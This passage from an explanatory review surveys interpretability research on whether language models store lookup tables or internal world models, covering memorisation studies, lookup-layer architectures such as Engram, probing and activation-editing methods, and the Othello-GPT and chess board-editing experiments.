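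Huang and colleagues also replaced the activations for parts of the prompt with activations from unrelated text. Many later tokens in the recited passage did not change. A closing bracket, for instance, depended on the opening bracket and not on the words that started the recitation. They conclude that a model may store information about only some of the tokens and fill in the others as it would in any text.

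Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, found memorisation easier to isolate. The study compared famous speeches, poems and legal texts that a Pythia model had memorised with similar texts that it had not. The activation of a single neuron distinguished memorised tokens from others with 99 per cent accuracy. Changing such activations could also suppress recitation, and Slonski reports that this did not make the model worse overall. But a neuron could indicate that the model is reciting without containing any of the text.

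Eichin and colleagues removed memorisation from fully trained Pythia models by altering a small set of parameters, mostly in the lower layers. This result fits less well with the idea that recall is spread throughout the network. They also found that training on other text tends to overwrite passages that models memorise after many exposures, so repetition has to restore them. This interference is much weaker for passages that models memorise after five or fewer appearances.

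However, a model can sometimes still produce a passage it seems to have forgotten. Huang and colleagues tested three earlier methods for making a model forget a passage, then varied the prompts by moving their boundaries or replacing words with similar ones. For two of the methods, this raised the share of passages they could recover in full from 22 to 56 per cent. A lookup table keyed on the exact prompt would have returned nothing for the altered prompts.

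### Networks with real tables inside them

If a language model has to store facts and common phrases, a real lookup table might store them more efficiently than layers of arithmetic. Two designs from January 2026 add such a table to a Transformer.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, developed by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. They argue that an ordinary Transformer has to imitate lookup by calculation. In one example from earlier research, a model read the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". The activations for "Wales" represented a country in the first layers, the title a few layers later, and Diana herself only at the sixth layer. A table could have supplied the result in one step.

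At each position in the text, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens. It first merges variants of the same word, such as "Apple" and "apple", which reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent. Even so, there are nearly 10^15 possible sequences of three tokens, far too many for a table. Engram therefore uses hashing, in which a fixed formula converts each sequence to a row number. Different sequences sometimes share a row, so Engram uses eight formulas, each with its own table, and two sequences are unlikely to share a row in all eight.

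Each row holds a list of numbers, not an answer. The network learned these numbers in training and can add them to its activations. It first compares them with its current activations, which carry information about the rest of the text. If the numbers do not fit, it multiplies them by a number close to zero before adding them. This helps with collisions and with words that have several meanings.

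Cheng and colleagues compared the design with a mixture of experts, a network with many alternative blocks of parameters that uses only a few of them for each token. To make the test fair, they kept the total number of parameters fixed by replacing 17 of the 72 selectable blocks with a table of the same size. Both models trained on the same 262 billion tokens and used 3.8 billion parameters for each token.

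| | Without a table | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion |
| Parameters in the table | 0 | 5.7 billion |
| Loss on held-out text | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The lower loss shortens the compressed text by only about 0.7 per cent, but the table did not increase the model's total size. More surprisingly, reasoning improved more than general knowledge did. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the work the table saves. Activations in the fifth layer of the model with Engram most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the model without it, which left more layers for other processing.

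A table could not replace the rest of the network. In smaller experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied the share of inactive parameters (those the model does not use for a given token) that they gave to the table. The loss was lowest at 20 to 25 per cent. It rose again when the share was much larger, because the network had too few parameters left for calculations that depend on context.

They also switched the table off in a finished model. Its scores on factual questions fell to between 29 and 44 per cent of their previous level, while its scores on reading comprehension stayed between 81 and 93 per cent. The network had never run without its table, so some of the drop may come from the sudden change. Still, the large difference between the two kinds of task indicates that the table held much of the factual knowledge and that reading comprehension depended mostly on the rest of the network.

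The other design, Large Lookup Layers (Tseng and De Sa, 2026, *L3*), looks up only the current token, but a token can have up to 512 entries. A common word such as "then" has all 512, while a rare fragment such as "orm" has one. The network's activations determine how much weight each entry receives.

Tseng and De Sa use a compression algorithm to decide how many table entries each token gets. The algorithm, a variant of the Lempel–Ziv–Welch method from 1984, collects sequences that occur often in the text, and each one adds an entry for its last token. This roughly doubled the improvement from the table compared with giving every token the same number of entries.

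Adding two of these layers to a model that uses 2.6 billion parameters per token raised its average score on five tests from 55.6 to 57.0. The layers also brought the model's total to 7 billion parameters, so this comparison holds the amount of calculation fixed but not the size. Tseng and De Sa also compared smaller models that had lookup layers against mixtures of experts of the same total size, and the lookup models did better in every case. But they trained all of these models on relatively little text, and mixtures of experts may need more to show their full benefit.

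Engram and Large Lookup Layers are evidence against treating lookup and compression as opposites. At a fixed size, the model that predicted held-out text best kept some of its parameters in a lookup table. When size is limited, storing answers wastes space if a shorter rule could produce them, as with the sums modulo 113. An athlete's sport has to be stored because no shorter rule would produce it. A good compressor of human text should therefore contain many stored facts, and finding them in a language model is not evidence that it lacks a world model.

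A table like Engram's also doesn't explain how a model could keep track of a situation, because its keys are at most three tokens long. Any record of what happened earlier in the text has to be in the activations that the rest of the network computes.

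## How changing a model's activations can tell a world model from a table

Tic-tac-toe has only 549,945 legal sequences of one to nine moves, so a program could store the board that each one produces in a lookup table. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that the program would predict every board correctly, yet it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. They therefore define a world model by what happens inside a system.

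Only 5,478 different boards can arise, so the table stores each one about 100 times on average, under different sequences of moves. As in Block's tree, nothing in the table connects two sequences that lead to the same board. Another program could keep a single board and update it after every move. The two programs would always give the same answers, so no test of their answers could tell them apart.

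### A definition of a world model

Li and colleagues treat a network as a function f that turns an input X into an output Y. X describes some part of reality, which they call the world, W, and a process α produces X from W. They split the network at one of its layers into f1, which computes the activations Z from X, and f2, which computes Y from Z.

The activations contain a world model, M, if there are two simple functions, φ1 from W to M and g from Z to M, such that

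g(f1(α(w))) = φ1(w)

for every state w of the world. The right side simplifies the world directly, for instance by noting what is in each square of a board. The left side gets the same result from the activations alone. The table below applies the definition to an imaginary network that predicts players' moves in tic-tac-toe, and to the network that OpenAI trained on Amazon reviews.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tic-tac-toe network | Review network |
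|---|---|---|---|
| W | The world | A game in progress | People writing reviews |
| α | How the world produces the input | Writing down the moves | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| X | Input | The moves so far | The text so far |
| Z | Activations | Activations at one layer | Activations at one layer |
| M | World model | The contents of the nine squares | The writer's mood |
| g | Reads M from Z | A weighted sum for each square | Picks out one unit |
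| Y | Output | Probabilities for the next move | Probabilities for the next character |

The functions have to be simple because an unrestricted g could compute almost anything from the activations, so its success would reveal little about the network. Experimenters choose the permitted class in advance, often linear functions, which only add up the activations with fixed weights. The equation needs to hold only approximately, and a network that satisfies it may still rely partly on local rules. The definition also covers only the current state of the world, so a network can meet it without being able to predict the effects of actions.

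Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude networks that meet the definition trivially. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it from the input. If a network receives a picture of the board, for example, finding the board in its activations shows nothing about what it has learned. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of some facts, such as which capital belongs to which country, so Li and colleagues want more evidence before they call the geographic information in language models learned. Floris Takens proved that, in many systems with n variables, 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the structure of the whole system. A network that merely stored recent measurements would therefore seem to have modelled the whole system.

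A world model is "emergent" if no simple function can read it from the network's output. This definition excludes world models that the task requires. A network trained to print the board after each move has to represent the board somewhere, even if only in its last layer. Finding a board representation in a network trained only to predict the next move is more interesting.

The "causal" condition excludes a model that the rest of the network ignores. The activations might have two parts, one that contains the board and another that f2 actually uses. To meet the condition, the world model must predict some aspect of the output. If h picks out that aspect, there must be a function φ2 such that

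φ2(g(z)) = h(f2(z)).

In the review network, the aspect is whether the text is favourable. The network wrote positive reviews when researchers fixed the mood unit at one value and negative reviews when they fixed it at another. This world model is causal but incomplete, because a complete one would determine the whole output and the mood unit does not determine which character comes next. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in ChatGPT, but think that small networks, such as those that learn modular addition, may have one.

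### Reading the state with a probe

To look for a representation of the board in the tic-tac-toe network, a researcher would run the network on many games and record its activations at one layer, along with the real board at each move. The researcher would then train a probe, which serves as g, to predict the board from the activations, and test it on held-out games.

A probe can succeed by memorising the answers. Suppose a lookup table has one activation for each of its 549,945 entries and sets it to 1 when that entry is in use. A linear probe could learn separate weights for each entry in its training data and so memorise the corresponding board, but it would fail on entries it hadn't seen. With language, the same words appear in both training and held-out text, so a probe that memorises facts about words can still succeed on the held-out text.

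Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to read the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary is given a fixed tag at random, so "kettle" might always have tag 17. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity.

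| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise random tags nearly as well as it predicted real ones. Its accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden units to 10 lowered that accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point and made the probe much more selective.

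However, selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), scores on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a language model with random parameters. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that a control task gives each word a single tag, whereas real words are often ambiguous. For example, "watch" can be a noun or a verb, and a probe has to use the context to tell which.

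Even a highly selective probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Researchers have to change that information in the activations to find out whether the network uses it.

### Editing the state

Suppose the probe for the top-left square computes a number p, which is 1 for a cross, 0 for an empty square and −1 for a nought. It does so by measuring how far the activations z extend in some direction v, where v has length 1. To make the probe read q instead, the researcher replaces z with

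z + (q − p)v.

For example, subtracting v changes a reading of 1 to 0, which removes the cross. The edit doesn't change the activations in any direction at right angles to v. The researcher then runs the rest of the network from the edited activations and compares its output with the correct output for the new board.

A table keyed on the moves would respond to an edit differently from a network that uses the board. If the table's activations happened to contain a readable board that it never used, editing that board would have no effect. If the edit changed the key, the table would return the entry for some other sequence of moves, or no entry at all. The other sequence's entry could happen to be right if a real game could produce the edited board, so the best test is a board that no real game could produce.

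Suppose the network has learned to predict players who always complete a line when they can. In one game, crosses and noughts hold two corners each, the other squares are empty, and crosses play next. The player has exactly one winning move, the empty square between the two crosses. The researcher now changes the network's activations so that both noughts become crosses. All five empty squares then complete a line, and a network that works from the board should divide its probability among them. No entry in the table does this, because in every real game with only the corners full, the player has one winning move and takes it.

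Li and colleagues recommend testing the causal condition on activations that no real input produces. A researcher would have plenty of impossible boards to try, because 14,205 of the 3^9 = 19,683 ways to fill the nine squares never occur in a real game. A table keyed on the board instead of the moves could pass this test if it had entries for impossible boards. But before looking up an entry, a model using such a table would have to turn the moves into a board, and that board would be a world model.

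A failed edit is less informative than a successful one. The network never had to respond to impossible boards in training, so it might handle them badly even if it normally uses a board. In a Transformer, the activations for earlier moves still contain the old board, and later layers can copy it from there, so researchers may need to edit several layers, as they did with a network that plays Othello.

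In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether a network would carry an edited state forward. Their network has 192 activations at each time step and predicts the motion of two colliding discs in a simulation. They edited the activations once to change one disc's velocity, then let the network run for 12 steps without new observations. Its predictions followed the new trajectory closely enough to meet criteria they had set in advance. The edit moved the activations in only four dimensions, though its effects soon spread to the rest. Edits to a disc's position failed the controls for specificity. The network's training data included trajectories with changed velocities, so the successful edits do not show how it would respond to an impossible state.

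### Swapping activations between runs

Researchers can also take the new activations from another run of the same network. This method is called an interchange intervention or activation patching. They run the network on a source input and save some of its activations. They then run it on a base input, replace the corresponding activations with the saved ones, and see how the output changes. According to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), the advantage is that the source input and the proposed algorithm together determine what the inserted values should mean.

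Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third. If the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sums are 3 and 9. Copying the activations thought to hold the 9 into the base run should then change its output from 6 to 12, because 9 + 3 = 12. Neither original run gives that answer. A table with a separate entry for every combination of three numbers has no intermediate sum to replace.

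Some activation swaps would also work on a model that uses a lookup table. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of inserting activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", those activations matter for recalling the location, but they might just contain the key to a table of landmarks. Swaps are better evidence of a world model when they combine part of one state with part of another and the output fits the combination.

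The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that performs its task perfectly but gives a different answer from the predicted one after some swaps, so it does not implement the proposed algorithm. The same paper introduces distributed alignment search, which uses training to find the directions in the activations that give the best score, without changing the network's own parameters.

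### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues warn that a swap can produce the right output through a route the network does not normally use. They demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0. The output therefore normally comes from the third unit alone.

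With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping along the direction that combines the first two units equally changes the hidden values from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction appears to be where the network stores x, but the swap did not change the third unit. It transferred information from the unused first unit to the dormant second one.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model prefers "Mary". They swapped activations between sentences that had the two names in opposite orders, to try to make the model prefer "John". They did this at two places in the eighth layer: a block that earlier research had found unimportant to the task, and the residual stream, the running total that all the layers add to. The table shows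 how much each swap reduced the preference for the correct name. At 100 per cent the model has no preference on average, and above that it prefers the wrong name.

| Place | All activations | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Swapping the block's activations along the learned direction had a large effect, but swapping all of its activations had almost none. Most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The effect of the direction in the residual stream largely survived the same removal, and they accept that direction as genuine.

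Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check also rejects good explanations. They applied it to the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees produces the output. Some changes to the second and third units cancel out in the output, so the check counts part of the third unit as disconnected. The remaining part has only 20 per cent of the effect, so the swap from 1 to 5 produces 1.8 instead of 5. They also regard the search in GPT-2's block as a failure to find anything, because the learned direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model may share a task, so a partial effect can still matter.

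The reply weakens that check, but comparing with a swap of all the activations is still useful. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how changing part of a state can have more effect than changing all of it. For small changes, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. In one model that completed film reviews, changing a learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as swapping the whole state did. The rest of the state must therefore have pushed the answer back by about twice the effect of the full swap.

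Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to how researchers train the direction. Distributed alignment search usually rewards a larger effect on the output. When they instead rewarded matching the effect of swapping the whole state, most of the excess disappeared in all 14 models they tested. An ordinary probe is less prone to the problem because it is trained only to read the state correctly, and a dormant direction by definition carries almost no information about the state. An edit based on the probe can therefore be a fairer test of whether the network uses the information the probe reads.

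### Activations outside their normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that several common kinds of edit produce activations unlike any that the network computes from real inputs. This can be harmless, for instance if the unusual part has no effect on later layers. But it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

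In one of their examples, a small circuit assigns an input to class A if its score is above zero, and to class B otherwise. The researchers add the average difference between the two classes to the activations for a class B input, and the circuit changes its answer to A, as expected. However, all of the new score, 0.5, comes from a unit that is inactive for every real input of either class, so the edit doesn't show how the circuit normally recognises A.

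Some experiments push activations far outside their normal range. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes one in which Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that tracked the Golden Gate Bridge, and held it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern can affect the output, but no ordinary text would make it so strong.

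Impossible boards lie outside the network's experience by definition, so this objection seems to count against using them, but they can still consist of normal parts. In the tic-tac-toe example, each corner can hold a cross in a real game, and only the combination is new. A researcher can keep the activations for each square at a normal strength and report how far the whole state lies from real ones. An accidental pathway might flip a choice between two classes, but it is unlikely to give the right moves for hundreds of impossible boards.

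Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising edited activations that differ from real ones. In a test with artificial data, the distance between the two fell from 0.032 to 0.007 on their measure, and the edits remained more than 99 per cent accurate. They caution that a smaller distance does not rule out an active hidden pathway. An edit may also seem harmless in the contexts researchers test but change the network's behaviour in others, and nobody can test every context.

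### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Interchange interventions need a map between the activations and the variables of the proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm fits any network that solves the same task. The proof mainly assumes that every layer keeps all the information about the input, and that suitable activations at any layer could produce any output. Both assumptions are roughly true of many real networks.

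Sutter and colleagues also tested this on Pythia language models, using a task like the one with Mary and John. They proposed an algorithm that checks the order of the names. With an eight-layer neural network as the map, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly, even when the language model had random parameters and could not do the task. With a linear map, it fitted well only after the model had learned the task.

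The complicated map failed when the test sentences contained names missing from its training data. It had apparently memorised something about particular names, like a probe that succeeds on Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Testing a map on new cases can expose some false matches, though Sutter and colleagues found that others still held on new examples. They conclude that researchers have no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Restricting maps to linear functions avoids this problem but would miss any information that a network stores in another form.

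A large enough probe can itself supply the world model, just as a large enough decompressor can contain the text, so researchers need to count the probe's size. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how many bits are needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The total includes the bits needed to describe the probe, counted either directly or through prequential coding.

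A probe that memorised the board for each entry in the table of tic-tac-toe games would need about 14.3 bits per board, or 7.8 million bits in total. Writing out the boards without a probe would take the same number. If a network instead represented the squares in 100 activations, a linear probe would need 2,700 weights to classify each of the nine squares as a cross, a nought or empty. At 16 bits per weight, that is 43,200 bits, less than 1 per cent of what the memorising probe would need.

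Limiting the program's size does not by itself rule out every false match. If the table's key contains the moves, a very short program could compute the board from the key by replaying the game. But the same program would work equally well on the input, so the board would not count as learned.

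## Editing the board inside models that play Othello and chess

The tic-tac-toe network in these examples is imaginary, but *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested a real network in this way, using the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and every trapped disc then flips to that colour. A player with no legal move passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

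An Othello disc can change colour many times during a game, and a list of the moves doesn't include the colours. Yet the colours determine which moves are legal.

Li and colleagues trained a Transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. It has eight layers, 512 activations per move at each layer and about 25 million parameters. Each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc had its own token. The tokens' starting values were random, so the network started with no information that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board at all. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and a second on about 112,000 championship games.

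They then gave the network new games and checked whether the move it rated most likely was legal. It chose an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network and 5.17 per cent for the championship version. The test is fairly easy, because most positions have several legal moves and the network has to find only one. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, had the network generate 1,000 whole games by drawing moves at random according to its probabilities, and 885 of the games had no illegal moves.

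### Room for stored games

Whether Othello-GPT could have memorised its training games depends partly on how many bits it takes to record a game, and therefore on how many games are possible. Yong and Yong (2019), in *An estimation method for game complexity*, estimated this number by playing games at random and multiplying together the number of legal options at each move. Averaged over enough games, this product approaches the total number of legal games. For tic-tac-toe, the method gives about 255,000 complete games, and the true number is 255,168. For Othello, 48 million random games gave an estimate of 6.47 × 10^54.

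Identifying one game among that many takes log2(6.47 × 10^54), or about 182 bits, assuming the code has the rules built in and only records which legal move came next. At that rate, 20 million games take up 3.64 billion bits. The network would not need to store the order of the games, which saves about 0.46 billion bits and leaves 3.18 billion.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| The 20 million training games, in any order | 3.18 billion |
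| Every bit of 25.3 million 32-bit parameters | 810 million |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 91 million |

At the capacity Morris and colleagues measured, shown in the last row, the network has room for about 570,000 games, less than 3 per cent of the training data. Even if every bit of every parameter stored part of a game, the network could hold only about a quarter of the training games. Random play makes some games likelier than others, so an average game takes somewhat fewer than 182 bits, but not few enough to make up a 35-fold difference.

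A table that listed the legal moves for each board, instead of for each sequence of moves, would be much smaller but still too large to fit in the model. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) puts the number of possible positions at roughly 10^28.

Li and colleagues tested for memorisation more directly by training a new network without any games that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The network trained on 20 million games that began with the other three moves, and its error rate on games that began with C5 was 0.02 per cent. A table of training games would have had no entry for any of these sequences. Some of the same boards could have come up in training through other sequences, but the network receives only the moves.

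These results rule out stored games but not local rules. For example, a network might learn that B4 is usually legal if one player has just taken C4 and the other holds D4. Othello-GPT would have room for 91,000 such rules at 1,000 bits each. The rules would work just as well in games that began with C5. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, from 2025, finds neurons in the network that behave like rules.

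### Reading the board

Li and colleagues next trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the activations. They tried linear probes and small two-layer neural networks, on both trained and untrained versions of Othello-GPT. The table gives the percentage of squares each kind of probe got wrong at the layer where it did best.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
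|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Two-layer network | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

Calling every square empty would give an error rate of 47 per cent. The probes do much better even on the untrained network, because its random weights still preserve some information about which moves have been played.

The two-layer probe got about one square per board wrong on the network trained on random games. On the untrained network it was hardly better than a linear probe, although it should have done well there too if it was complicated enough to work out the board itself. Training had evidently made the board much easier to recover from the activations. Linear probes did poorly, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not store the board in a simple linear form, which later turned out to be wrong.

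### Flipping a disc

To find out whether Othello-GPT uses this board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. Suppose a probe reads a white disc on E6 and the researchers want a black one. They calculate how the probe's loss L, measured against the board they want, depends on each of the 512 activations x. They then move the activations a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

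x' = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where α sets the size of the step, and repeat this until the probe reads black. The moves in the input stay the same.

Changing one layer was not enough. In one reported example, the next layer restored the disc to its original colour. The researchers therefore edited the activations for the latest move at five successive layers, letting the network compute each layer before editing it.

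The test used 1,000 boards that legal play could produce and 1,000 that it could not. If the edited board had, say, eight legal moves, Li and colleagues took the eight moves the network rated most likely and compared the two lists. They counted one error for each illegal move on the network's list and one for each legal move missing from it.

| Edited board | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
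|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The two lists are the same length, so every wrong move takes the place of a right one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the network gave exactly the right list for at least 94 per cent of the reachable boards. The figure for the unreachable boards is at least 97 per cent.

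A table of games or an accidental pathway is unlikely to give the right moves for nearly 1,000 unreachable boards, so this is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal board. But the test is easier than it may seem, because flipping one disc leaves most legal moves unchanged. Without the edit, the network's list contained only about 1.3 wrong moves on average, so the edit had to replace just one or two. A local rule that read a few squares of the internal board could do that. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the network works out legal moves by one general procedure.

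Li and colleagues also used the edits to find which squares mattered to a particular prediction. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about which legal moves experts prefer.

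### Mine and yours

Othello-GPT stores the board in a linear form, as the current player's pieces and the opponent's rather than as black and white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine" (the colour of the player about to move), "yours" or empty. On 1,000 held-out games, the best probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Linear probes for black and white reached only 75.0 per cent, and two-layer probes 98.7 per cent.

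Suppose one activation is positive when the disc on E6 belongs to the player about to move and negative when it belongs to the opponent. If the disc is black, the activation is positive on black's turns and negative on white's. A linear probe for "mine" can use the activation directly, but a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse the sign on white's turns, which it cannot do with fixed weights. A two-layer probe can do this by combining the activation with information about whose turn it is.

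Linear probes also made editing much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction. The table compares the average number of errors from this method with the average from Li and colleagues' more complicated one.

| Edit | Without the edit | Li and colleagues' method | Adding a direction |
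|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Removing a disc without changing whose turn it is is a severe test, because the resulting board could arise only in a game with a pass. Every move adds one disc, so if nobody has passed, the number of discs determines whose turn it is. The network still gave the right moves for almost all of these boards.

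Nanda and colleagues also worked out part of how the network computes the board. Each move specifies the square it fills, and a filled square stays filled. The network's first layer passes this information on from every earlier move, and a probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from filled ones rises from 76.8 to 98.9 per cent in that step. The activations also represent which discs have just flipped, as directions. Subtracting the direction for one flipped disc reduced the errors on the resulting board from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network evidently uses this information too.

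The internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the network first had all 64 squares right with the layer at which its list of legal moves was first correct. From about the thirtieth move, the list was sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. As the board fills up, most of the empty squares become legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. However, edits to the internal board still worked in late positions, with an average error of 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one circuit for choosing moves.

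*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that a separate linear probe for every square misses some of the board's structure, because squares and colours are distinct concepts. It describes a probe that represents each square and each colour once and combines them. Cao and colleagues found that this probe was almost as accurate as the separate probes (99.20 per cent against 99.37) with 56,582 weights instead of 98,304. The encoding of the board in the activations therefore has a shorter description than an encoding of 64 unrelated squares would.

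The result also holds for other kinds of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in very similar ways.

### When simpler rules make editing harder

Edits can fail even when a probe reads the board well. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) tested networks trained on simplified versions of Othello. One change let players place a disc next to an existing one without trapping anything, and another stopped discs from flipping. Every editing method worked on both reachable and unreachable boards under the standard rules, but each simplification made editing less reliable.

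With the simpler placement rule, the only method that worked used a map fitted from boards to activations, the opposite direction from a probe. On an index of editing success, it scored 0.78 for reachable boards and 0.61 for unreachable ones. When discs also never flipped, a probe could still read the board at every move, but editing with it failed. The map worked only if the researchers fitted it separately to a single point in the game.

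The paper suggests a reason for part of this. If discs keep the standard placement rule but never flip, the square determines the colour of its disc. The training games then contain no information about what would follow if that disc were the other colour, so the network has no correct response to learn. Edits may work unusually well in standard Othello because its discs change colour so often. They may therefore work less well in other systems, even those that have world models.

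### Chess from human games

The Othello results came from artificial games, and researchers had much less success with the version trained on championship games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship version had too little data. To test this, Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the larger collection of human Othello games.

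The networks had 25 million and 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger one made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess program. That setting is rated roughly 1300, the level of a casual club player. In a sample of 100 games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying stored games.

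Karvonen trained linear probes to identify which of 12 kinds of piece, if any, was on each square. As in Othello, the probes used "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. On 10,000 held-out games, they were 99.6 per cent accurate for the larger network and 99.1 per cent for the smaller one. On untrained networks, they were about 75 per cent accurate.

Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move and deleted it from the activations by subtracting the corresponding direction. For example, if the network was going to move the pawn on C2, Karvonen subtracted the direction for "my pawn on C2". The network then chose five moves in each of 5,000 positions, and Karvonen checked whether they were legal on the board without the piece and on the original board.

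| Network | Legal without the piece (%) | Legal on the real board (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, not edited | 40.5 | 99.9 |
| 50 million parameters, edited | 92.0 | 85.4 |
| 25 million parameters, not edited | 41.0 | 99.8 |
| 25 million parameters, edited | 90.4 | 81.8 |

On its own, the rise from about 41 to 92 per cent could have a simple explanation. The unedited network scores badly mostly because it moves the missing pawn, so an edit that merely discouraged it from moving that pawn would remove most of these errors without involving a board.

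The other column is better evidence. After the edit, the larger network's moves were legal more often on the imaginary board than on the real one. At least 6.6 per cent of its moves must therefore have been legal only if the piece was gone, such as a queen move onto the square where the pawn still stood. Before the edit, only 0.1 per cent of its moves were illegal. These moves are hard to explain unless the network uses the same internal board to work out where its other pieces can go.

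The chess edits were less precise than the Othello edits. About 8 per cent of the model's moves were still illegal on the edited board, and deleting one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the activations.

The chess network also represented the strength of the players, which has no equivalent in random Othello games. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent on an untrained network. Player strength helps predict moves because weak and strong players play differently.

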